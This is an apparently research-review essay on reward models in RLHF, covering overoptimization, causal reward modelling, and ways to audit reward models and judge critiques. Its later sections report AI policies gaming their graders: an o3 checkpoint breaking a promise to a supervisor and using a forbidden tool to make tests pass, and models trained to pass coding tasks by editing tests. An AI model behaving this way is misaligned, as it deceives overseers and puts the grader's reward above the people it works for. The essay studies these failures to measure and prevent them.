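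The method assumes that a good response reflects what the user wanted. That assumption fails when someone asks for help with something dangerous, because the decoder can treat a refusal as off-topic and a harmful answer as relevant. The causal assumption improved the model only because Lu and colleagues switched the signal off for pairs where it conflicted too strongly with the rater's choice, and trained on those pairs in the ordinary way.

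Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that another correction can make reward models worse at selecting responses. A developer who regards the clustering of scores by prompt as a bias might subtract each prompt's average score. This doesn't change the ranking of responses to any one prompt. But when the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, the subtraction lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the subtraction removed that information.

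### Choosing between reasons and varied data

Only new comparisons or outside knowledge can separate two features that always occur together. But if the features sometimes occur apart, causal structure can help a reward model learn more from those few cases, as the adversary did when 10% of the comparisons were mismatched.

Varied data can have the same effect when developers know which features to separate and can produce suitable responses. For example, they can easily separate correctness from length by shortening a correct answer about February and padding a wrong one. The kind of variety matters, though. Lu and colleagues' decoder learned more from four responses to each of 20,000 prompts than from one response to each of 80,000. Several responses to the same prompt share its intent and differ in style, so the decoder can learn to ignore style.

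Explaining ratings should help more when informative responses are rare or expensive, or when a rater mentions a feature that nobody thought to vary. Existing experiments don't establish this for chatbots, because the robot study used simulated reasons and its most varied datasets covered only four tasks.

A direct test would start with comparisons in which correct answers are nearly always long and confident. One group of raters would judge more pairs of this kind. A second would spend the same amount of time on pairs edited to separate length from correctness, and a third would judge ordinary pairs and write reasons. The developer would train a plain predictor on each group's choices, another model that uses the third group's reasons, and a control model that gets those reasons assigned to the wrong pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a similar control, training some models on average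 ratings from other prompts.

All the models would then be tested on long, wrong answers and, separately, on confident, wrong ones. If the edited pairs help with length as much as the reasons do, varied data is enough to handle a feature developers have already identified. If the reasons also help with confidence, which nobody edited, they add something the edited pairs lack. If misassigned reasons work equally well, the content of the reasons makes no difference. The test pairs would all have to come from outside the original distribution. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that successfully removing a bias, replacing it with another and overcorrecting it can look identical on the data used to check the correction.

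The developer would also need both new human ratings and verified answers for the test pairs to distinguish a reward model that generalizes badly from one that correctly predicts the raters' mistakes.

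## Which reward models hold up when a policy is trained against them

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed set of unfamiliar responses. Training a policy is a harder test because the reward model's scores determine which responses become common. If the model overrates a rare response, training can make that response common.

### How training magnifies errors

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives response y to a certain prompt, and r(y) the reward of that response. With the usual penalty, of weight τ, for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy is

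π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, write D(π, π₀) for the divergence of any policy π from the starting one. Substituting the formula for π\* gives

expected reward − τ × D(π, π₀) = τ log Z − τ × D(π, π\*)

The term τ log Z is the same for every policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the total is highest when π equals π\*.

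As τ falls, a response becomes more common whenever its reward is above the average for the policy's current responses to that prompt, regardless of its true quality, which doesn't appear in the formula. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses this kind of reweighting to argue that RLHF can amplify errors in the learned reward. Gans generally recommends learning accurate probabilities first and applying preferences to them afterwards, because developers can then change the preferences without losing information.

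### Long answers to hard questions

Suppose a reward model has learned to score responses by the formula

r = 0.4 × correct + 0.6 × long

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. On easy prompts, the policy can write either a long, correct answer or a short, wrong one. On hard prompts, it can write either a short, correct answer or a long, wrong one, such as "28" or a paragraph defending 29. The starting policy is correct 70% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Raters always prefer the correct answer, and 90% of the prompts in the data are easy. The reward model ranks every easy pair correctly and every hard pair wrongly, so its held-out accuracy is 90%.

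When the policy is trained with τ at 0.1, the results differ between easy and hard prompts. On easy prompts, the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, so training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and nearly 100% of answers are correct. On hard prompts, the reward is 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the wrong one, so training divides the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4. Those odds start at 7 to 3, so 24% of answers are correct after training.

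Overall, correctness rises from 70% to 92%, so a developer who checks only this average and held-out accuracy will see nothing wrong. But if half of users' prompts are hard, only 62% of answers will be correct, fewer than before training. Training makes the policy worse whenever more than about 39% of prompts are hard.

The next table shows what happens at other values of τ. A lower τ means a weaker penalty, so the policy moves further.

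| τ | Average reward, half the prompts hard | Correct answers, half hard | Correct answers, one in ten hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 76% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 78% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 73% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 52% | 90% |

The average reward keeps rising, while correctness rises and then falls. At first, the gains on easy prompts outweigh the losses on hard ones. Once almost every answer to an easy prompt is correct, those gains level off, but answers to hard prompts continue to get worse.

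Suppose instead that raters can't check the answers to hard prompts, so they prefer the long, wrong ones. The same reward model now predicts every rating, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. Training against it produces the same policy, which still gets only 24% of hard prompts right.

A reward model that had learned what causes ratings would help only if raters respond to correctness alone. It would then give length no weight, and training would raise correctness on hard prompts as well as easy ones. But if long answers fool the raters, the model will reward length, because length does cause some of their ratings. Neither an ensemble nor fresh ratings from the same people would correct this.

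### The rise and fall in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

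They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the policy improves at first, and β measures how much the proxy's errors lower the gold score as optimization continues. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

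Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but didn't exploit the proxy more than smaller ones did. With the divergence penalty, policies reached a higher proxy score at a given distance, but the gold score didn't improve, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

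They also used the formula to estimate how much retraining the reward model on fresh labels would help. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4. The formula can't hold for very large k because each round would be too short.

One result favors judging reward models by their predictions. Gao and colleagues expected two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out data to withstand optimization equally well, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data, and found weak evidence that they do. But the proxies all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model's labels. Those labels were correct by definition, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work because it excludes cases in which raters' choices don't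 reflect what they want.

The pattern persists in newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their scaling law, derived from information theory, accounts for how a proxy's accuracy depends on the amount of preference data it learned from. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and held across model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods.

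### When accuracy is a poor forecast

Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a policy trained against a reward model with low prediction error can still have high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best policy. For example, suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining response is worth 0, but the reward model gives it a 2. The average error is 0.002. With τ at 0.2, training raises the bad response's share from 0.1% to 13%. With τ at 0.1, its share rises to 96%, and the average value falls from 0.999 to about 0.04.

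*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and two 2025 papers, by Kim and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, which found that ranking accuracy is an imperfect guide to how a policy will behave after training. The experiments in *CriticHack* show how a reward model can look accurate and still train a policy to make a particular mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using reward models that score camera images of each attempt.

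| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer, a learned reward model | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| The simulator's own measure of success | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Before training, Robometer seemed to work well. Given a random successful attempt and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. Most failures were easy to recognize, though, because the robot made little progress. When the failure was opening the upper drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. These were only about 17% of failures, so they had little effect on the average.

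The success rate rose by 10.2 points, so a developer who tracked only that would also have been satisfied. But upper-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points, because they scored far above the failures in which the robot did almost nothing. The increase also appeared on a physical robot, where upper-drawer failures made up 8.3% of attempts for the starting policy, 24.2% for policies trained with Robometer, and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure.

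Luo and colleagues turned the formula for the optimized policy into a test that developers can run before training. They sort the starting policy's attempts by outcome and compare the average score of each kind of failure with the scores of the attempts it could replace. A failure that scores higher than those should become more common. In a task where the robot had to stack one cube and ignore another, they used the test to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. The share of attempts that did so rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The test was right in all nine studies where they ran it. It works only if someone has already identified the kind of failure and the starting policy produces it at least occasionally.

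### Goodhart's law and incentives

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that targeting a measure makes it less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the problem in 1975 while discussing British monetary policy. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens.

The simplest problem is noise in the reward model's scores. Training a policy to score highly favors both good responses and responses the reward model happens to overrate. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. More accurate prediction increases that share. But this kind of noise only makes the real gains smaller than they look, so it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

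Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses outside the range of the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs and worse beyond that. A correlation between length and quality can also fail because length never caused the quality, as when a policy pads its answers. A policy can also actively manipulate the reward model's score, though Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable of this.

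Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved a theorem about the case where the relation isn't causal. They studied people who adapt to a decision rule. Imagine that a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better applicants. If skilled programmers merely contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without raising their skill. Let Y be an applicant's true skill. Miller and colleagues define the improvement produced by a rule as

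average Y after people respond to the rule − average Y before

They call the response improvement if this is positive, and gaming otherwise.

The theorem concerns any procedure that can always find a rule that produces improvement, or report that none exists. Its inputs are data on people's features and skill, and how hard each feature is to change. Miller and colleagues show that such a procedure could also work out which variables cause which. If we know that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other, we can specify that contributions take no effort to change and everything else is prohibitively hard to change, then use the procedure to look for a rule that raises skill. If it finds one, contributions cause skill; otherwise, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every link gives the direction of each one. These directions generally can't be learned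 from observational data, so the procedure must contain causal knowledge from some other source. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect.

In RLHF, the policy is in the position of the applicant, and Y is the true quality of a response. A fixed set of ratings generally can't show which features a developer can safely reward. To find those features, the developer needs to know what causes quality. In the example with fooled raters, length causes high ratings but not correct answers, so knowing exactly what causes ratings would still not tell the developer how to give the policy good incentives.

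The theorem also doesn't show that every predictive reward model will fail. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that rewards only an effect of quality and still produces improvement, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. Something similar happens on the easy prompts, where the policy can write a longer answer only by writing a correct one. The penalty is small for responses the starting policy already writes often, so a reward for length is less dangerous if that policy's long answers are nearly always correct.

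Developers can also gain causal knowledge without building a causal model. When a new policy pads its answers, having raters judge them is close to running an experiment on length. This works if the raters can recognize padding. The Lucas critique, that relations fitted under one policy may fail under another, applies much less to these new ratings than to the old ones.

A feature may also not be simply causal or non-causal. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change an observable feature by doing something unobserved, which may or may not affect the outcome. For example, an answer may get longer because the policy has worked through more of the problem or because it has repeated itself. The reward model would have to distinguish these cases rather than always reward length or always ignore it.

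### Causal reward models in training

Yang and colleagues compared their reward model, CausalRM, with three others. CausalRM computes the reward from only part of its representation. The standard model uses the Bradley–Terry loss. GoalRM adds a training target that helps it represent the goal of a task. InfoRM has a bottleneck meant to discard information that isn't needed to predict preferences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with each reward model and checked the policy's final answers. The table covers two sets of problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

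| Reward model | Its accuracy, both sets | Policy's correct answers, both sets | Its accuracy, MATH only | Policy's correct answers, MATH only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 66.9% | – | 53.3% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 50.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 24.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 56.1% |

Across both sets, the more accurate reward models trained better policies, but the differences in accuracy were a poor guide to how much the policies would differ. InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard model, yet its policy did almost 20 points worse. On MATH alone, ranking the reward models by accuracy did not correctly rank their policies. The standard model was the most accurate, but its policy solved fewer problems after training than before, while the policy trained with GoalRM,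 the least accurate, solved more.

Yang and colleagues also plotted each model's predicted reward and the policy's actual accuracy during training. With CausalRM, the two continued to follow the same trend. Accuracy declined to some degree with the other three reward models, and with InfoRM it diverged sharply from the predicted reward.

In open-ended dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy to the standard one in 54.8% of comparisons and the reverse in 12.1%, and the rest were ties. On unfamiliar prompts, the CausalRM policy's advantage over the GoalRM policy was smaller, at 31.6% to 17.8%.

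It is less clear that CausalRM works because it has found the causes of people's preferences, since it learns from the same comparisons as the standard model. If length predicted the reward, the adversary would remove length from the part of the representation meant to be irrelevant to the reward, but the part that determines the reward could still use it. The method may simply prevent a model from relying too heavily on any one shortcut.

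CausalRM resisted at least one planted shortcut. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Planting the phrase lowered CausalRM's accuracy on the original kinds of dialogue by 1.7 points and the standard model's by 11.4 points. InfoRM lost only 4.0 points, but its mathematics policy had collapsed, so resisting a known shortcut doesn't guarantee that a reward model will hold up in training.

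Luo and colleagues' remedy for the drawer problem is better evidence for causal reasoning because they changed one thing and observed the effect. They re-rendered the images of each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position. Robometer then scored the new images, so the robot could no longer get any reward for opening the upper drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points and upper-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. They used the same Robometer model and no new labels. But the researchers knew which objects to ignore because the instruction named the right one, whereas a request for help with an essay doesn't specify what a reward model should ignore.

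Correcting for a single feature may not be enough for text models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The formula for the rise and fall of the gold score in reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of that score. Correcting for length changed how well the policies did at a given distance from the starting policy, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

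### Gaming rubrics and critics

A grader who knows the right number and applies the rubric rule "gives the right number of days" would reject a long answer that gives 29. But if the long answer leads a language model applying the rule to accept 29, the policy can exploit that mistake like any other error in a reward model. For example, RoboReward-8B rates each attempt on a rubric from 1 to 5, yet training on its ratings raised upper-drawer failures by 11.6 points, slightly more than Robometer did.

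A policy can also learn what a fixed rubric leaves out, which is why Motwani and colleagues kept adding criteria.

Critics, or generative reward models, can themselves game the measures used to train them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested several ways of checking a critique against a human one. Recall, the share of the rater's points that the critique covers, agreed best with the paper's own labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it matched them on 94% of the critiques. But rewarding recall tended to cause reward hacking, so the paper used the overlap score and a cheaper judge for training, even though this combination agreed with the labels only 86% of the time.

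Stated reasons give developers more to check than a single score, but once a reward depends on the reasons, training favors whichever reasons score well. The critique-matching method limits this by giving no reward when the verdict is wrong, though it still relies on a language model to decide whether two critiques make the same point.

### Policies that learn what the grader wants

In all these examples, training could exploit an error without the policy representing the reward model. A more capable policy may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a policy that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

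To test whether a model follows the grader or the users, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader.

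The documents have to say that the grader and users prefer different things. In early experiments that mentioned only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognized the setup as a test and chose whatever they expected the evaluators to want.

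They tested the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead, perhaps because the original model already did.

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' preferences changed much less.

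Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
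| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what its documents said about the grader. In one case, it noted in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but concluded that the grader would want the tests to pass. It used the tool after promising not to.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one question of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

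The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The experiments also used an automatic code grader. A reward model trained on human ratings of chatbot answers gives fewer clues about what it rewards, so it may be harder for policies to track.

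If policies do learn to follow their graders, a better reward model, whether it predicts ratings or explains them, will improve how policies behave while they expect it to score them. Neither kind can detect reward-seeking from responses that are exactly what the developers wanted, and neither determines what a policy does when it concludes that nobody is grading.

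## Which reward models can be audited

Auditors look for faults in a reward model before a policy can exploit them. For example, Robometer gave high scores to robots that opened the wrong drawer.

Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a long, wrong answer about February 2100. An auditor needs to find out what produced the score. If it was the length, the auditor also needs to know whether raters wanted long answers or the model learned to use length as a proxy for something else they wanted. The finding is of little use unless developers can correct the fault without making other scores less accurate.

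### Reward models built from readable parts

One design scores several attributes separately and adds them up. Developers take an existing reward model and train an extra layer on its internal activity to predict ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They then combine these predictions in a weighted sum, for example

r = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × detail

with each attribute scored from 0 to 4. Suppose a long answer that gives 29 gets 3 for correctness and 4 for detail, so its reward is 3.3. A bare "28" gets 4 and 0, so its reward is 2.8. An auditor can see that detail decided the ranking. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 would reverse it, with rewards of 3.1 and 3.6.

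But the auditor can't see why a wrong answer got 3 out of 4 for correctness. The layer that predicts correctness might rely on the answer's length. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* makes this objection to attribute-based models, and adds that rating every attribute costs more than picking the better answer and leaves more room for raters to disagree.

Sparse autoencoders avoid the extra ratings because they find features without being told what to look for. An earlier project, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to search a finished reward model for the features that did most to raise or lower its scores. The newer paper builds the autoencoder into the reward model, which it calls SARM. In the largest version, the first half of a Llama 3 model condenses the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers that nobody can interpret. The autoencoder re-expresses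 them as 65,536 features and sets all but the 192 most active to zero. The reward is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is a weight learned from ordinary comparisons. An auditor can list the features that contributed most to a score and look up their labels.

Auditors need to check the labels, though. The feature labeled as ethical considerations raises scores, but the texts that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who trusted the label might conclude that the model rewards ethics when it partly rewards a stock closing line. A score can also have up to 192 terms, which is a lot to read for one response.

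In principle, developers can correct a fault simply by changing a single weight. The researchers multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant. As intended, scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else, though this alone doesn't show that the model ranked answers better.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses far fewer features. It selects the 128 that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern, then trains a small network on these 256 alone. With 1,000 labeled examples per task, the network was more accurate than every other method tested on truthfulness, and more accurate than most on two safety datasets. However, it has a hidden layer, so an auditor can read its inputs but not how much each one adds to the score.

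### What readability costs

Readable models don't always predict worse. The table compares three of them with opaque models. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of winning to a response that won than to one that lost, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Readable model | Measure | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, which scores attributes | RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
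| SARM, which weights sparse features | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Movva and colleagues' 32 features per dataset | AUC | 0.672 | 0.766 |

The opaque model in the first two rows is an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison with SARM is fairer because both models were trained on Skywork's collection of 80,000 pairs. About two-thirds of SARM's lead comes from questions with several equally good answers, and SARM is slightly behind on factuality and safety. When the researchers replaced its trained autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4, so the readable features seem to have helped.

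These differences are small beside the effect of better data. The Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs scores 86.5 on the same benchmark.

Movva and colleagues' method loses more, but most of the loss occurs before the readable step. The method starts with text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each response. The readable features keep 84% of the embeddings' improvement over chance, but the embeddings contain less information than a full reward model uses. They are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers from their analysis. An auditor using this method therefore wouldn't learn whether raters could spot a wrong answer.

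Developers can also add readable features to an opaque model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. On HH-RLHF, AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The text still affects the score in ways nobody can interpret, so the added features improve accuracy more than they help an auditor.

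### Rewriting a response twice

Most reward models aren't built to be readable, so auditors have to test them from outside. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers isn't enough to show that a model rewards length, since the long answers may also be better. Asking a language model to change only an answer's length doesn't solve this, because it will make other changes too, such as fixing typos.

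RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, therefore rewrites each response twice. The first rewrite reverses the feature under study and the second restores it. The estimated effect is the average of

score of the rewritten version with the feature − score of the rewritten version without it

The researchers tested the method on a feature that shouldn't affect the score, which was whether a film review begins with a vowel. They asked whether a reward model called FsfairX gives higher scores to reviews that begin with a vowel, and they planted typos only in those reviews.

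| | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect of vowel, one rewrite | Effect of vowel, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, many typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Starting with a vowel lowers the score by an estimated 1 point on average when we use one rewrite, but by almost nothing when we use two. Let e be the true effect of the feature, and let c and d be the value of the rewriter's tidying for responses with and without the feature, respectively. Comparing originals with single rewrites gives e − c for the first group and e + d for the second. If the groups are the same size, the average is e + (d − c)/2, which is biased whenever tidying helps one group more than the other. When both versions have been through the rewriter, the tidying cancels out.

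As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. Both rounds of rewriting cost about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

RATE's guarantee holds only if a rewrite has the same side effects in both directions and those effects add to the reward independently of the feature. RATE is less reliable for length, because material that makes an answer longer may also make it more useful.

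Even so, RATE's results on length suggest that simple comparisons can mislead auditors. For several leading reward models, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. They also examined a model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct FsfairX's biases, including length. It had improved less on length than simpler measurements suggested, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

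### Proposing explanations and testing them

With RATE, the auditor has to name the feature in advance. Contrastive explanations, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, also starts from a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity and correctness. It edits the responses along each attribute and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. Neither method can reveal a preference for a feature that wasn't chosen beforehand.

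He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the features itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads pairs of responses that the reward model has scored. For each pair, it writes short descriptions, called mechanisms, of what the higher-scored response does and the other doesn't. A smaller model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several mechanisms for each new pair, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."
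3. Another language model adds each behavior to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the edited responses. A mechanism passes both tests if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
5. The researchers use DPO to train the explainer to favor mechanisms that passed both tests over those that didn't.

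The table shows the results for FsfairX on 300 new pairs, using a 4-billion-parameter explainer. For the last column, a language model read each mechanism and picked the response that the mechanism fit better.

| Source of the explanation | Adding it raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Passed both tests | Fitted the higher-scored response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
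| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, and the final explainer outperformed the much larger model it had learned from. But more than half of its mechanisms failed at least one test. At least 43% of them failed even though they correctly described the higher-scored response, so a plausible description of that response often doesn't explain why it scored higher. An auditor should test each explanation before acting on it.

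Requiring both tests also guards against the bias that RATE corrects. If every rewrite scores higher because it also tidies the text, removing a behavior may appear to help as much as adding it, and the mechanism won't pass both tests. Neither RATE nor this requirement guards against side effects that reverse with the edit, such as extra length.

One of the paper's examples shows a serious fault in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, which rewarded the appearance of step-by-step working. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The model gave 4.8 to a response that went through several incorrect steps and got 24, and 2.4 to one that just gave 4. Adding step-by-step working to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing it from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

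### Whether a critique explains its verdict

A generative reward model may still need these tools even though it writes out its reasons, because its critique can match a rater's reasons point for point without being the basis of its verdict.

A critique is faithful if it describes the evidence that determined the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests this indirectly by keeping the judged texts the same and changing a cue that isn't evidence about their quality. If the ranking changes, the cue influenced the decision, and if the explanation changes, the cue influenced how the judge justified it. The test can expose unfaithful critiques, but a judge that passes could still misdescribe the evidence it used.

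*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also measures whether judges mention the cue. For example, the researchers label one response "human" and the other "LLM", then swap the labels. They record how often the verdict changes and how often the written reason mentions the label. If the verdict often changes with the label but the reason rarely mentions it, an auditor who reads only the reasons will miss the bias.

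A model sometimes settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways it can then justify a wrong answer. It can state a false premise ("2100 is divisible by 400, so February has 29 days") or a true premise from which the answer doesn't follow ("2100 isn't divisible by 400, so February has 29 days"). An auditor can catch either error by checking the argument, but a critique that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons is harder to catch.

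How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies by model and task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps were necessary for the answers of 16 leading models. On grade-school mathematics, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's steps were necessary. But Grok-4's reasoning mode scored only 1.4% for faithfulness on sentiment classification, lower than Grok-4 without that mode. Judging the tone of a response may be closer to classifying sentiment than to arithmetic, so results from mathematics may make critiques look more faithful than they are.

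Training can widen this gap. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that when developers reward only the final answer, accuracy can rise without the reasoning becoming more important to the answer or sufficient to reach it. Developers who train reward models on verdicts alone run the same risk. The paper also found that training first on a small set of expert reasoning improved both properties, as did adding rewards for them.

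A critique may be good enough for an auditor if it helps predict what the reward model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether one language model's explanations help a second model, the observer, predict the first one's answers to altered questions. Explanations written before the answer had no clear advantage over ones written afterwards, so putting the critique before the verdict doesn't by itself make it more informative. Stronger observers gained less from explanations. On one set of questions, the stronger observer correctly predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

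### When an accurate model misrepresents the people it predicts

If an audit shows that a reward model barely responds to correctness, raters may still care about correctness, even if the model predicts their ratings well. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this kind of inference from a model to the people it predicts, using simulated people whose decision rule was known.

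In one task, each simulated person chose 200 times among four slot machines whose average payouts drifted. In one version, they learned from the payouts and picked the machine that seemed best about 92.5% of the time. Xie trained several models to predict the next choice from earlier choices and payouts. To test how much each model relied on payouts, Xie replaced each person's payouts with someone else's and left the choices unchanged.

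The true decision rule gave the actual choice a typical probability of 70% with the right payouts and 9% with the wrong ones. A fine-tuned LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters gave it 68% with the right payouts and 56% with the wrong ones. Someone who looked only at LLaMA would conclude that payouts hardly mattered to these people, but apart from some random picks, their choices depended only on payouts.

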